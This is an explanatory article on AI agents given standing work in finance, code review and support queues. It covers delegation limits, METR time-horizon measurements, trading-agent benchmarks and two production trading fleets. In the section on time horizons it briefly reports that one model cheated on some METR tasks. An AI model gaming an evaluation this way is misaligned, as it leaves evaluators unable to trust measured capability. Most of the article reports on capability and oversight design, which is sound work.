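# Long-running AI agents in portfolio monitoring, code review and ticket queues, and the limits on what they may do alone

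## How standing work is handed to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run code, send messages, place orders or change records, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Many agents do single jobs with a clear end, such as fixing one bug. Organisations now also give them standing tasks, which someone assigns once and which continue until someone stops them. An investment firm has an agent monitor a portfolio, a software team has one review every code change its programmers propose, and a shop has one answer customers who write about late parcels and refunds.

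*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a system of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, E is the environment it acts on, such as a brokerage account or a code repository, and U is the user or institution that delegates the work. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and limits. Handing over a standing task mostly means setting up the harness. Someone writes down the goal, connects the data, issues the credentials, chooses what will trigger the agent and names the person to alert when something goes wrong. A rule against selling more than 5% of a holding is more reliable when the account rejects larger orders than when it is only an instruction, which the model might not follow.

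Delegating standing work to an AI agent also gives it authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from simply dividing a job into parts, because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) calls this grant of authority a mandate, which specifies what the agent may do on someone's behalf and which that person can revoke. Revoking the mandate is different from switching the agent off. If a software vendor runs the agent and the customer holds the mandate, for example, the vendor can switch the agent off and the customer can revoke its authority.

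### The basic cycle

An agent on a standing task is usually idle until an event starts it. The event may be a scheduled time (every weekday at seven), an alert (a price has crossed a threshold) or a new item (a customer's message has landed in the queue). The harness gathers the standing instructions, the new item and any notes from earlier runs, and passes them to the model. The model reads them and calls tools, reading each result before calling the next, until it has enough information to decide what to do. It then either acts or proposes an action to a person, records what it did and stops until the next event.

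An agent with standing work has to decide whether to do anything at all. Ferreira calls this the activation problem, and lists the options as acting, asking, monitoring, deferring, escalating (passing the case to a person) and deliberately holding back. In one of Ferreira's examples, a personal agent learns in quick succession that an important work system is in trouble, that relatives are writing about something at a child's school, and that its user has sat still for hours. It can notice all three and still fail, by interrupting three times or by raising the wrong one first. Ferreira offers a theory and reports no experiments, but the problem is easy to recognise in a portfolio agent that wakes every hour and should nearly always conclude that nothing needs doing.

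That is also why the record matters when nothing happens. If the agent logs only its actions, a week with no entries could mean a calm market or a broken price feed, and the owner can't tell which.

### Three senses of "long-horizon"

People call agents "long-horizon" for three quite different reasons, and a failure in one case looks little like a failure in another.

In a single long run, the agent works for several hours on one job, such as moving a program from one database to another. Each step builds on the last, so mistakes compound. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on agent testing, calculates that if each step is 95% reliable, a chain of twenty steps comes out right only 36% of the time. That estimate is too harsh because it assumes the agent never catches its own mistakes, but it explains why long runs need checkpoints.

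An agent with standing work is woken repeatedly. Each run may last two minutes while the task goes on for months, which makes continuity difficult. Zhu and Cai point out that conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record and lasting authority are separate things, and any of them can survive without the others. For example, an agent may keep its permission to trade after it has lost the note explaining why the firm bought the shares. Small error rates also add up over many runs. An hourly check that raises a false alarm 1% of the time produces about seven false alarms a month.

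In a queue that never empties, the items are mostly independent of one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Tickets in a refund queue are similarly short and separate, but the volume is large, odd cases are bound to turn up, and an agent that misreads one rule can misapply it to hundreds of customers before anyone checks.

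Many standing tasks mix these. For example, a portfolio agent that runs briefly every hour may start a three-hour investigation when a company publishes its accounts.

### What a task time horizon measures

Headlines about AI that can do "a week of work" usually go back to another measurement, METR's task time horizon. It is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that an agent should complete at a given rate of success. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time. In simplified form the curve is

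p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The latest figures date from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

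METR's headline numbers are 50% horizons, but few people would hand a refund queue to an agent that fails half the time. Horizons are much shorter at a stricter standard. Metavert lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17.4 hours for 50% success and about 3.1 hours for 80%. From those two figures, the formula predicts about 97% success, or one failure in thirty, on a fifteen-minute job, which is perhaps the size of an awkward support ticket. This is an extrapolation, and METR publishes no horizons for success rates this high because a few faulty tasks could swing the result, but it is still closer than the 50% horizon to what a queue's owner needs to know.

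The time-horizon estimates are uncertain in other ways too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of the three figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

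The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent far less. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can safely be left alone, and Zhu and Cai explicitly reject that reading. In practice, that depends on how often the agent must ask and how people answer, which only records of real use can show.

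The test tasks are also more self-contained and clearly specified than standing work. They are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and a program can score them. A real portfolio or code base comes with history that nobody wrote down. Averages also hide differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An owner would want to know which group a given ticket belongs to, but the horizon doesn't show this.

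Figures from inside companies suggest that the tidiness matters a lot. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. The estimated horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to extrapolate the benchmark-based estimates from a general index of model capability, but an error of 2.3 times would not explain differences this large.

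How well agents perform depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from it that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, a monitoring job, and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Many standing agents do monitoring, so the 79% is encouraging, though about one check in five still went wrong. Agents do worse still on work that needs judgement. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

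### Report, propose, act

If capability scores cannot settle how much to leave to an agent, someone has to set a delegated boundary, which separates what the agent may do alone from what it may only propose and what it may never do. Three verbs describe most of what agents are allowed to do. An agent that *reports* tells a person what it found and changes nothing. An agent that *proposes* prepares a specific action, such as an order ready to send, and waits for approval. An agent that *acts* carries out the action, and people learn of it afterwards if they check. Some organisations define finer distinctions as formal levels of authority.

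An agent's authority to act, propose or only report is set separately for each action. For example, a support agent might issue refunds up to $50, propose larger ones and only report suspected fraud. The right level of authority depends largely on whether people can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues class financial trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders as irreversible, and drafts and flagged records as reversible, and they want tighter limits on authority over the irreversible ones. Reporting is almost entirely safe, but once people rely on an agent to tell them about problems, a missed report can also do damage.

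People can check an agent's work at different moments. Sign-off means a person approves an action before it takes effect. This can prevent a mistake entirely, but it takes time on every case and depends on how carefully the person checks. Tomašev and colleagues draw on management research to ask how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Review afterwards lets the work go ahead and suits actions that are easy to reverse.

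Reviewing only a sample of the agent's decisions takes even less staff time, but it misses most errors. Suppose an agent settles 1,000 refunds a week and gets 2% of them wrong, and a supervisor reads 50 at random. The supervisor will see, on average, one of the 20 wrong refunds each week, and will see none in more than a third of weeks. Sampling is therefore more useful for estimating the agent's error rate over many weeks than for correcting individual refunds.

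### One event in each setting

Suppose a fund owns shares in a manufacturer and their price drops 40% overnight. An alert starts the agent, which must first check whether the fall is real, because a stock split lowers the price of each share without reducing the value of the holding. If the fall is real, the agent looks for news and reads the fund's written limits. A reporting agent then messages the portfolio manager. A proposing agent also attaches an order to sell part of the holding, though the order may be out of date by the time the manager sees it. An acting agent sells without waiting for approval, up to any cap the fund has set. Waiting could increase the fund's loss if the price keeps falling, but selling immediately could mean selling at the bottom of a panic.

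A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone accepts it. Its arrival starts the agent, which reads the changed lines and the code around them and may run the tests. The agent can report by leaving comments, or propose by suggesting a correction or recommending approval. Acting means approving the change and merging it into the shared code. Delay does less harm here than in a falling market, and the team can revert (undo) a merged change. Reverting restores the code but not customer data that the faulty version deleted while it was running.

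A customer asks for a refund because a $60 lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, the photograph and the shop's policy. It can then summarise the case for a member of staff, draft a reply and a refund for sign-off, or pay the money and send the message itself. The small sum tempts a shop to let the agent act alone, but the shop may not hear about its mistakes, because a customer who gets too much seldom complains and one who is wrongly refused may shop elsewhere.

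| | Portfolio | Code review | Ticket queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives | A price alert, a news item or a scheduled check | A pull request | A customer's message, with an order record behind it |
| What a correct result is | A defensible decision within the owner's limits; skilled people may disagree | Real defects found, with few false alarms | The outcome that the facts and the policy call for, and a customer whose problem is over |
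| How soon an error shows | At once for a mistaken order; months for poor judgement, and luck blurs it | Minutes if a test fails; otherwise when the faulty code runs | Days if the customer complains; perhaps never if not |
| What people can undo | An unsent order; after a trade, only a second trade at a new price | Comments and merges; not lost or leaked data | A draft; not a sent message, and a payment only with difficulty |

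## Agents that watch markets and portfolios

Banks mostly use agents to report. At JPMorgan's private bank, AI systems review market moves, research and clients' positions overnight so bankers can spend the day with clients. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reports that AI tools raised the private bank's gross sales by 20%, and that the bank expects each banker to eventually serve up to 50% more clients.

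In June 2026 JPMorgan also announced agents, due later in the year, that could work much longer without a person. Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, said the new agents could run for an hour or two rather than two or three minutes, and compared them to a manager who splits up a problem and delegates the parts. He also said that long-running agents did not quite meet the standard for company use yet because of security concerns, according to *摩根大通计划年内部署更强大的AI智能体 可自主运行更长时间* (牛, 2026), a Chinese report of the same interview.

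Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that agents at UBS, the Swiss bank, send advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example that a client's annuity is about to mature and the money needs reinvesting. The agents draw on meeting notes, account records and emails. Once an adviser approves a transaction, they can carry out the trade or transfer themselves, so approval is the only step left to a person. Morgan Stanley is building agents that send its advisers reminders and recommendations, but its head of AI for wealth management said that agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

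### Sorting alerts

Some alerts require only simple arithmetic. If a fund may hold no more than 10% of its money in one company, an ordinary program can spot a breach more reliably than a language model can. An agent can then help find out whether a purchase or a price rise caused the breach, check how long the fund's rules allow for correcting it, and draft a note to the manager.

Compliance alerts take more judgement. Banks run automatic rules over customers' payments to catch possible money laundering. The rules also flag many innocent payments, so staff close the harmless alerts and pass the rest to investigators. An agent can collect a customer's history and recommend a decision. It can also close alerts itself, which saves far more time but is riskier, because people have little reason to reopen a closed alert.

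Suppose the rules flag 10,000 payments a month and 200 of them are truly suspicious. An agent that gets 95% of each kind right will pass on 190 suspicious payments and 490 harmless ones, so investigators read 680 alerts instead of 10,000. It will also close the other ten suspicious alerts. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since an agent that closed every alert would be right 98% of the time but catch no suspicious payments. A random sample of closed alerts would probably miss all ten, so planting known suspicious cases in the queue and counting how many the agent closes would be more informative.

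To judge how well an agent monitors, a bank needs to know what share of important events the agent missed and what share of its alerts were false. JPMorgan's sales figure and UBS's alert count measure neither. Sales can rise even if an agent does poorly on both, particularly in a rising market, when clients are easier to sell to and a missed warning costs less.

### Agents that trade for customers

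Robinhood, a US brokerage for retail investors, lets agents place orders. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect their own agents, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app for people with no technical knowledge. A customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it, chooses a model and gives it instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood said only that the service was coming soon to eligible US customers.

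The instructions can be as simple as "buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood also plans "Loops", which turn a strategy into a standing task. A Loop might check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions are met, or look for opportunities overnight.

Robinhood lets an agent use only the money in its separate account, and the customer can cap the size of its trades. By default, the customer must also approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off at any time. If a Loop finds a trade at 3 a.m. and needs approval, the order has to wait until the customer wakes up. Customers who want a Loop to trade overnight therefore have a good reason to turn approval off, which leaves the account balance and the trade cap as the main protections.

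Agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account. Much of this activity is probably agents looking things up, since the tools provide market data as well as trading, although Roberts describes the uses as transactions.

Other firms have set different limits on what agents may do. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), the assistants can analyse portfolios and place trades, but users must approve the trades, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. JPMorgan announced in October that it blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, though it still supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved providers. This distinction is sensible because a customer's password lets an agent do nearly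 everything the customer can, whereas a data connection can be limited to reading.

At a conference in June, two Robinhood executives explained why financial advisers were not yet using agents to trade for clients. Steve Quirk, the chief brokerage officer, thought it would take time. Robinhood's agents traded only shares at that stage, and Quirk saw far more people using AI to understand why the market was moving or to find ideas, then investing themselves or paying someone to manage their money. According to InvestmentNews, Robb Baldwin, who founded the company's business for advisers, said current rules do not allow registered investment advisers to hire an AI agent to manage clients' money.

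Under these positions, a retail customer may hand an agent a task that a professional may not. The obvious difference is that customers risk their own savings, while advisers handle other people's money and owe them duties. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice and compares an agent's suggestions to those of the internet or a friend. Roberts notes that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

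### A benchmark that separates skill from exposure

Researchers usually judge financial agents by their trading returns, often in a backtest, which replays past prices and lets the agent trade as if they were current. A good return can come from skill, luck, or owning shares while the whole market rises. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) built a benchmark in November to distinguish between these causes.

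Six models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks over three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, when prices mostly rose. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones. After every fifth trading day, the model received a summary of market conditions, its portfolio, and price indicators and recent headlines for each stock. It replied once with its orders, which were filled at the next day's opening price, with costs deducted. It could hold up to ten stocks and keep the rest in cash. Wang made 91 runs, some with real names and dates and some with aliases.

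For each run, Wang fitted the agent's daily returns to the equation

r = alpha + b1·market + b2·size + b3·growth + b4·momentum + error

where r is the return above that of safe short-term government debt. The four factors are the returns from holding the market as a whole and from leaning towards small companies, growth stocks or recent winners. The b terms are the agent's exposures to them. An investor could get those returns cheaply through index funds, so evidence of skill has to come from alpha, the part that the exposures don't explain.

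No run had a statistically significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence against an edge, because a year of daily returns is so noisy that a single run would need an alpha of around 14% a year to reach significance. The average over all the runs is more informative. It was -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%, so any general edge is likely to be very small. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry sector, and the agents' choices did about as well as the random ones. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a customer who picks a model because its agent had a good year is mostly relying on luck.

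| Total return, % | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | -18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4 | -12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | -5.9 | +67.4 |
| Best model | +8.1 | +1.4 | +25.4 |
| Worst model | -0.6 | -8.4 | +0.9 |

*Wang's results. Models traded under aliases; each figure is a model's average over its runs, but the best models had only one run per period.*

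The agents lost less than the index fund in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they bought and sold at bad times. At the market's peak on 19 February they had 69% of their money in stocks, on average. At the bottom on 23 March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. People also sell after a crash and buy back after the recovery, but an agent that does this is poorly suited to looking after a portfolio.

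A trend-following rule, which compares short- and long-run average prices and contains no forecast, made more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. In 2022 five of the six models did better than the rule on average. The comparison also favors simple rules more than it appears to, because Wang tested five of them, and an investor would have had to choose the trend rule in advance. The other four rules each made less in 2026 than four of the six models did. The 2020 results are also flawed because Wang drew the stocks from today's largest companies, which had all done well enough to become large.

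The agents were much better at following rules than at picking stocks. In one experiment, Wang added an instruction to the prompt to hold at least 30% cash when market conditions looked uncertain or risky. Across six paired comparisons with one model, the instruction cut the average share of money in stocks by 30.3 points and the largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points, but had no measurable effect on returns overall. A fixed 30% cash floor raised returns by 11.9 points in 2022 but lowered them by 21.4 points in 2020, when the market recovered quickly.

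Wang therefore advises people to supply their own strategy and to set cash and exposure limits in both the prompt and the account, instead of leaving market timing to the model. The experiments tested the cash rule only in the prompt, where it worked well, but a limit in the account still holds if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

### What it means for a standing monitor

Wang's agents had no tools or long-term memory, and they ran about once a week. If a holding fell 40% overnight, an agent might not run for days. When it did, it could not look up whether the company had split its shares, and it would have no record of why it had bought them. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a monitor that runs continuously would miss an event or raise a false alarm, and tools could lower both rates.

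One of Wang's tests comes close to monitoring. The agents sold a stock they held 31.4% of the time after a bad headline about it. When Wang hid the headlines, they sold the same kind of stock 31.2% of the time, so they were apparently reacting to the price and not to the news. Selling would not have helped, because these stocks beat the index fund over the next 20 trading days. This is a reason for an owner to let an agent report bad news before letting it sell on bad news.

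Reacting faster may not help the agents either. Wang found that prices moved with the news in the first hour, and that trades made an hour after a headline earned no measurable return. Trades made within minutes showed no clear gain, but that test covered only 58 trading days. Long-running agents that read the same public headlines would probably also pick stocks poorly, even if they read them sooner. The findings apply less well to agents with private data or a tested strategy, and Wang did not test the most capable models.

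### Why backtests flatter agents

JPMorgan's researchers published a more favourable result in July 2026. Eight agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models sorted market conditions into four types, such as stagflation, and moved money between investments accordingly. Almazora reports that in simulations covering about two decades, all eight beat a standard portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds after allowing for risk, and the best earned 0.7 percentage points more a year. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) adds that they also beat the bank's own rules-based model.

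Two decades is a much longer test than most, but it mostly covers years described in the models' training data. This creates a risk of look-ahead, in which an agent makes a simulated decision using information from after the date of that decision. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash could sell shares at the right time in a simulation without being able to predict the next crash. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. Yet in Wang's trading runs, showing models the real company names didn't make them better at choosing stocks. The possibility that a model is using memory is therefore a reason to ask for controls before believing a backtest, but it doesn't prove the result false.

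Look-ahead can also occur when a backtest matches news to prices by date alone. Suppose a company announces good results at 4.05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. The agent can then read the announcement and buy at that day's 4 p.m. price. Wang tested a rule that bought shares on good company news and bet against them on bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade with news matched by date, but it lost 0.067% when the backtest withheld each headline until it had come out and traded at the next opening price.

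Trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio (the return above cash divided by how much the return fluctuates) from 0.43 to 0.22 in a reproduction of TradingAgents, a popular open design in which several agents play the staff of a trading firm. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case in a review of 18 studies. None fully documented its handling of information timing, model memory or trading costs. Of the 16 for which memory was relevant, 11 reported nothing about it. One study chose its agent's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test.

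These are gaps in reporting, and a study that omits a detail may still have handled it properly. Practice is also less bad on looser criteria. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems and found that 47 stated explicit trading costs and 50 kept their data splits in time order. Still, anyone considering an agent based on a backtest should ask for the return after costs and a test period that begins after the model's training ended.

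### Slow agents and stop-loss orders

Backtests can also hide delays, because a simulated order doesn't have to wait for the model's output. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic trading systems. All of them wait for a model and for outside data, and ten also wait while several agents exchange messages. In their tests, TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision, even in its fastest configuration. They estimate that about ten seconds is typical for daily trading.

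A four-minute delay hardly matters to someone who reviews a pension once a month, but it matters a great deal when an agent is responsible for a stop-loss, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. Suppose the level is $92 and the share is falling by $1 a minute. If the agent reads a price of $92 and its order arrives four minutes later, the share is already at $88. Wang and Saxena infer this danger from the delays and did not measure failed stop-losses.

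A stop-loss order already held by the broker can execute without waiting for a model, but it doesn't guarantee a price. If bad news arrives overnight and the share opens 40% lower, the broker sells at roughly that lower price. An agent's one possible advantage is that, given a few minutes, it might be able to check whether the news is true. An owner can use both, letting the agent investigate small falls and keeping a stop-loss order with the broker for large ones.

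Automatic limits also matter for the wider market, because many agents may react to a fall in the same way. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents that sold as prices dropped deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed the effect. Yet none of the seven systems with public code enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. None of them sends orders to a broker either, so whoever connects the code to a real account has to add the limits too.

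## What two fleets of trading agents did within their settings

DX Research Group (DXRG), a lab that builds trading agents, has run two large fleets of them and logged nearly everything they did. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues published the combined record in September 2026 in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

In the first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, people deposited real money in 3,505 vaults, accounts with one agent each. The agents traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend mostly on popularity. Owners could pause an agent or take out money it wasn't using, but they couldn't choose trades. They directed the agent with a written strategy and five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification.

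The second fleet, DXAP, has the same kinds of controls. Its agents use the crypto exchange Hyperliquid to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. They can bet on the price rising or falling. In most accounts, the agent trades an imaginary $10,000 at live prices.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026, and still running |
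| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | 4,984 ETH (a cryptocurrency), all real | Mostly paper accounts; six users traded real money |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in all, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| How often an agent wakes | About every 5 minutes | Every 15 minutes to 4 hours, or on an alert it has set |
| Decisions | 7.5 million | 231,638 turns |
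| Transactions | About 300,000 | 14,596 |

Agents in both fleets usually didn't trade when they woke, which is desirable for agents that wake so often. About 4% of the first fleet's decisions led to a transaction. The second fleet averaged one transaction every 16 turns, where a turn is one waking of the agent and can include several tool calls.

Neither fleet made money overall. Only 16.2% of the first fleet's vaults ended in profit, in a market where every trade cost 2.3% in fees. The second fleet had lost about $217,000 by 26 July, mostly in unrealized losses, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In mid-August, 15% of its active agents were up for the week, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders did.

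The laboratory was studying its own products, so it had little reason to exaggerate the losses. Barton and colleagues also retract three of their earlier findings. Their explanation needs more scrutiny, because they argue that the software around the model, which the laboratory builds, shapes an agent's behaviour more than the owner's written strategy does.

The second fleet's paper accounts also leave out some costs. Every order went through at the current price, with no slippage (the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get). Agents paid no funding, a regular payment between traders on opposite sides of a perpetual future. Both fleets traded crypto, and nearly all the agents ran on one of two Qwen models. The sizes of the losses probably won't carry over to a share portfolio, but the ways agents responded to their settings might.

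### Sliders, lists and written numbers

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the margin, the money the trader puts up for it. With $1,000 of margin and 5 times leverage, an agent holds a $5,000 position, and a 1% price move changes its $1,000 by 5%. Hyperliquid's *Margining* explains that the exchange checks leverage only when a position opens, and that the trader has to monitor it afterward.

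In the second fleet, each step up on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so an agent at level 5 would have leverage about 1.7 higher than one at level 1. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, far more than the market's condition or an agent's recent profits.

Barton and colleagues take this as evidence that settings outweigh written strategies. But an agent keeps both its sliders and its owner's written strategy from trade to trade, so the 60% can't separate their effects. A number in the written instructions could evidently steer an agent too. When owners specified a leverage, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between the written and actual figures, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

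The information on the agents' screens also influenced their choices, although nobody had meant it as a control. DXAP agents saw a list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. These accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The gap might only reflect a preference for assets that are moving, so the paper also compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which was not. Agents chose the third 1.75 times as often, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06.

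This comparison across a cut-off, called a regression discontinuity, is the paper's best causal evidence because the third and fourth gainers are otherwise much alike. Anyone with a portfolio agent could check for a similar effect. If the agent's daily summary shows the ten largest holdings, the agent may pay much less attention to the eleventh.

The order of the text also mattered in the first fleet, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on that fleet alone. Before launch, the laboratory moved one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, keeping the same wording and model. The share of agents' written reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Some agents then focused so much on fees that they held back from trading.

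When thousands of agents see the same market data, they can also act together without any contact. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. Each purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum that the other agents saw. The fleet also had 3,878 bursts of selling, each with at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. The same kind of herding deepened the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, but these agents were trading with real money. Even so, nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were taking the opposite side.

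### The same leverage in calm and volatile markets

An exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, a leveraged position when losses bring the trader's remaining money below the maintenance margin, a minimum share of the position's value. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* puts that minimum between 1.25% and 16.7%, depending on the asset.

The agents did not lower their leverage when prices were volatile, although a careful trader would. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the second fleet into six equal groups by how much the price had varied over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5.0 in every group, and positions in the more volatile assets were somewhat larger. The table gives returns in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

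| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | -10.6 |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | -34.3 |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | -44.5 |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | -49.0 |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | -54.9 |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | -98.2 |

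*Barton and colleagues' figures for positions closed between 8 June and 24 July 2026.*

Liquidations don't explain all of the decline in returns. Without them, the median return still fell from -8.5 basis points in the calmest group to -53.6 in the most volatile.

To see what fixed leverage does, suppose an agent puts up $1,000 and buys $5,000 worth of a token at $100, which is 50 tokens. If the maintenance margin is 5%, or $250, Hyperliquid's formula gives

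liquidation price = 100 - ((1,000 - 250) / 50) / (1 - 0.05) = $84.21

A fall of 15.8% therefore triggers liquidation. By then the agent has lost $789 of its $1,000.

The liquidation price is the same in both markets, but the chance of reaching it is very different. In the calmest group, hourly volatility of 0.31% is equivalent to about 1.5% a day if hourly moves are independent. The agent would gain or lose about $75 on a typical day, and reaching the liquidation price would take a move more than ten times as large.

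In the most volatile group, the typical daily move is 8.6%, or about $430, and liquidation is less than two such moves away. If price changes followed a bell curve, the token would reach the liquidation price of $84.21 on roughly one day in 20. To keep its typical daily gain or loss at $75, the agent could hold only about $880 of the token. That is less than its margin, so it would need no leverage.

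Real prices make sudden jumps more often than a bell curve predicts, so even the calm position is not perfectly safe. The fleet's liquidation rates are probably too low, because the paper accounts used a maintenance margin of only 0.4%. With that margin, the price in this example could have fallen 19.7% before liquidation.

Of the 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed momentum strategies, which trade in the direction of recent price moves, and had their trading-frequency slider at 5 produced 128 of the liquidations, or 62%, while holding only about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

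Owners chose these settings, so the comparison can't prove that turning down the slider would have prevented the losses. Owners who want an agent to chase price moves as often as possible may also give it other risky instructions. Seventy agents held positions under this combination, and a few may account for many of the liquidations. The platform could still have treated the combination as a warning and set a lower leverage cap before any of those agents traded.

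### Why stating the danger did not help

The laboratory first tried to make agents more careful through the prompt. Before opening a position, they had to calculate and state their liquidation distance, which is how far the price could move before liquidation. In the example above, the agent would have had to state 15.8%.

The requirement failed. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and their positions were the same size whether they stated it or not. Liquidation followed 5.8% of the time when they had stated it and 1.2% when they hadn't. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to mention the distance when they already planned an aggressive trade. The statements weren't randomly assigned, so the difference doesn't show that stating the risk caused liquidations. The unchanged position sizes are stronger evidence that stating the risk didn't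 restrain the agents, which could calculate a danger correctly and still use their usual leverage.

For this reason the paper proposes applying the limit when the agent places its order. The program that receives the order can measure recent volatility and reduce the leverage, whatever the agent has written. The paper reports no trial of this limit, but it does report a test of a simpler one called a bracket, which attaches two instructions to each new position, one to close it after a 2% loss and the other after a 4% gain.

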